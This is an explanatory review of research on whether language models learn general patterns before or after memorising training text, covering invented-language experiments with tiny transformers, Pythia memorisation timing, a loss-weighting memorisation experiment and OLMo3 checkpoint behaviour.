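The score comes from a sentence's total surprisal, measured in bits. One extra bit means that the model gives the sentence half the probability.

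1. A model that knows nothing gives each of the 60 words the same probability in all six positions. Every sentence then has a surprisal of 6 × log₂ 60 = 35.44 bits.
2. A model that knows the grammar perfectly, but doesn't remember which sentences it has seen, divides its probability equally among all grammatical sentences. There are 2 × 10⁶ of them, so each has a surprisal of log₂ 2,000,000 = 20.93 bits.
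3. The score is the model's surprisal minus that of the model that knows nothing. For perfect knowledge of the grammar, it is 20.93 − 35.44 = −14.51 bits.

A lower average score on the training sentences than on the other half must come from memorisation. The probabilities of all sentences can't add up to more than 1, so a model can make the training half more probable only by making the other half less probable, and nothing in the grammar favours either half. The lower score might reflect memory of whole sentences or of word pairs that happened to be slightly more common in the training text.

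The possible gain is small, however. Half of all grammatical sentences are in the training text, so even a model that gave them all its probability would reach only log₂ 1,000,000 − 35.44 = −15.51 bits, exactly one bit better. The cost to unseen sentences can be much larger:

| Model | Score on training sentences | Score on held-out sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Knows nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Knows only the grammar | −14.51 | −14.51 |
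| Gives 99% of its probability to the training sentences | −15.50 | −8.87 |

The held-out curve is therefore the more sensitive sign of memorisation.

### The familiar and held-out curves

The researchers trained three tiny transformers for a million steps each. At first, all three models' scores on familiar and held-out sentences fell together from about 0 towards −14.51. The smallest model's scores then stayed close to that value. The middle-sized model's score fell below −14.51 on familiar sentences while gradually rising above it on held-out ones. The largest model's scores diverged in the same way, but much more strongly.

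The researchers also measured how often a familiar sentence received a higher probability than a held-out one. At step 5,000, this was close to 50% for all three models. By then, each model had been trained on 640,000 sentences (128 per step), which included each familiar core about 13 times with different U words. The models showed almost no preference for the familiar cores despite plenty of opportunity to memorise them. This is much better evidence of early generalisation than the verb result because it doesn't depend on comparing two different thresholds.

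The three models' later behaviour fits an estimate of how much they could store. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random strings, which have no general patterns to learn, and found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. Remembering whether each of the 100,000 possible cores was in the training text takes about one bit per core, or 100,000 bits. The parameter counts below are estimates from the sizes of the models' layers.

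| Model | Parameters | Capacity | Familiar sentence preferred, late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | about 1,900 | 7,000 bits | slightly over 50% |
| 2 layers | about 30,000 | 106,000 bits | about 88% |
| 4 layers | about 208,000 | 750,000 bits | nearly 100% |

The smallest model had nowhere near enough room, the middle one had barely enough, and the largest had plenty.

Morris and colleagues themselves describe models as memorising until their capacity is full and only then generalising, which seems to contradict the curves. But their main evidence comes from separate models trained on datasets of different sizes. A model could memorise all of a small dataset but had to generalise to fit a larger one. This doesn't mean that a single model must fill its capacity with examples before it can learn a pattern. The largest model trained on the invented language generalised early, although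 it had far more capacity than it needed.

This order is likely in this language because learning the grammar saves 14.51 bits per sentence, perfect recall saves at most one more bit, and training tends to find the biggest improvements first. English has many cases where patterns help less relative to recall, such as *went*, which no pattern predicts. The curves show that a network doesn't have to begin by memorising, but not that it always generalises first.

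The researchers also tested how the models represent categories. In a second invented language, M words always precede N words, and P words always precede Q words. The researchers took the models' representations of these words and tested points on the line between the centre of the M words and the centre of the P words. These points do not correspond to any real word. Early in training, the models predicted an N word after points near M and a Q word after points near P, and their predictions changed smoothly in between. After long training, the largest model no longer predicted an N word even after the centre of the M words, though it still predicted N words fairly well after real M words.

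Wang and colleagues see this as evidence that models learn through categories. But analogy would also produce a smooth change, so early generalisation in this experiment doesn't show whether the models use rules.

### Word frequency first, longer sequences later

Michaelov and colleagues tested much larger models on ordinary English. Their 1,418 checkpoints came from several families, including Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters and two designs that aren't transformers. They took single words from web sentences that didn't occur in the models' training text, and tried to predict the log-probability each model gave to the word from three measures:

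- the log-probability of the word by itself, which reflects how common it is
- its 5-gram log-probability, or that of a shorter sequence if the full one never occurs in the corpus
- its similarity in meaning to the preceding words, calculated from a separate set of word representations

Together, these explained between 86% and 98% of the variance in log-probabilities at their peak, depending on the model. The peak came early in training, when the models relied most on word frequency. The fit then fell, but after the first steps of training it never dropped below 50%, even for the largest models. In every family, the models' predictions first followed the frequency of single words, then two-word sequences, then longer ones.

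A model that moves from short sequences to long ones is moving from broad averages to particular cases, much like a model that pools evidence less as training continues. This is not evidence that examples come first. A word's overall frequency is an average over every context it occurs in, and a two-word count is an average over every context that ends in the same word, while longer sequences are more specific.

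This result makes the verb experiment harder to interpret. If early predictions depend mostly on the last word or two, the early split between verb classes is more likely to come from the difference between "burritos to the" and "goes to the". Testing all the verbs in the same frame, such as "They ___ to the", would remove this difference. Houghton and Kapatsinski used that frame to check an untrained model's starting point, but not to follow the verb classes through training.

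### Passages memorised early

Larger models also start copying whole passages early in training. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) compares passages that the finished Pythia models could continue word for word for 32 tokens with passages that they couldn't reproduce. In the 1-billion-parameter model, memorised passages that occurred more than five times in the corpus were easier to predict by step 256 than passages that weren't memorised. For rarer memorised passages, the difference appeared by step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training.

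By step 10,000, the model correctly predicted more than 80% of the tokens in the memorised passages, almost twice the share in the other passages. Its score on BLiMP, a benchmark of grammatical sentence pairs, reached its first plateau at about the same time. The researchers conclude that the model memorises text while it learns basic grammar, or even before.

This is evidence against a simple order in which a model generalises first and memorises later. But a plateau comes at the end of a period of learning, so the model must have begun to learn grammar well before step 10,000. Pythia also trains on about 2 million tokens per step, so by step 256 it has trained on some 500 million, more than three times as many as GPT-2 had when its verb classes separated. The comparison is rough because the models and corpora differ, but Pythia may have learned some general patterns before it memorised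 the passages.

The researchers also found that training on other text kept interfering with the model's memory of frequently repeated passages, which may be why those passages needed repetition. It interfered much less with the rarer memorised passages. Whether the model keeps a passage in memory therefore depends on the rest of the corpus as well as on when it learned the passage.

### Turning memorisation up

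If general ability grew out of stored examples, making a model memorise harder might be expected to change how it handles new items. Zhang and Emami (2026), in *Memory Dial*, tried this with six models and five sets of multiple-choice questions. They put 50 questions from each set into the training text, with their answers, and kept the rest for testing. They then changed what the models were trained to minimise:

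loss = (1 − α) × standard loss + α × sharpened loss

The sharpened loss exaggerates the differences between the model's scores for possible next tokens, so it heavily penalises a model that doesn't clearly favour the correct token. Raising α from 0 to 1 increases the pressure to memorise.

Accuracy on the seen questions rose with α in all 30 combinations of model and question set, by roughly 3 to 38 percentage points over the full range of α, while accuracy on unseen questions changed by no more than 0.7 points. Evidently, a model can memorise a few items more strongly without performing better or worse on others.

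Some of the paper's supporting evidence is less reliable. The models predicted seen text better than unseen text, and the researchers report that this advantage shrank as α increased. They treat this as confirmation of stronger memorisation, but memorising the seen text should have made the advantage grow. The paper also lists GPT-2's accuracy on the same unseen science questions as 45.8% in one table and 63.2% in another, although the settings appear to be the same.

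The experiment provides little evidence about which kind of learning comes first. Training lasted only 449 steps, and the larger models had already been pre-trained, so most of their general ability was in place before the experiment began. Its result is also consistent with the finding that memorisation did damage in the invented language. There, the largest model had to memorise half of all possible sentences and was trained on them 128 times, while Zhang and Emami added only 50 questions per set.

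### From small models to large ones

Those 128 readings are one reason to be cautious about applying the later curves to large models. Pythia reads its corpus roughly once, although popular passages occur in it many times. A large model may therefore memorise a much-repeated passage while it is still learning general patterns from the rest. The results for Pythia fit this better than a single switch from learning general patterns to memorising.

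The early part of the curves is more likely to hold for real language, since Pythia ordered many adjective pairs correctly before those pairs had appeared in its training. But real categories are much less uniform than the invented ones, in which all ten words were interchangeable, so the same model might generalise early about adjectives and memorise early in other categories.

Very large models may not follow a steady order. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested checkpoints of OLMo3 with prompts that offered a shortcut to a wrong answer. In one test, the answers to three sums were 1, 2 and 3, and the model had to solve a fourth sum whose answer was not 4. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 81% after 2.17 trillion training tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its scores on standard tests stayed stable.

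That shortcut is a pattern in the prompt, not a memory of the training text. However, the models also switched back and forth in a test where the examples reversed the usual labels, so that positive film reviews counted as negative. In that test, a model could follow the examples or fall back on associations learned in training. A comparison of one early and one late checkpoint could have shown almost any order, so studies of large models need many closely spaced checkpoints to establish which behaviour came first.
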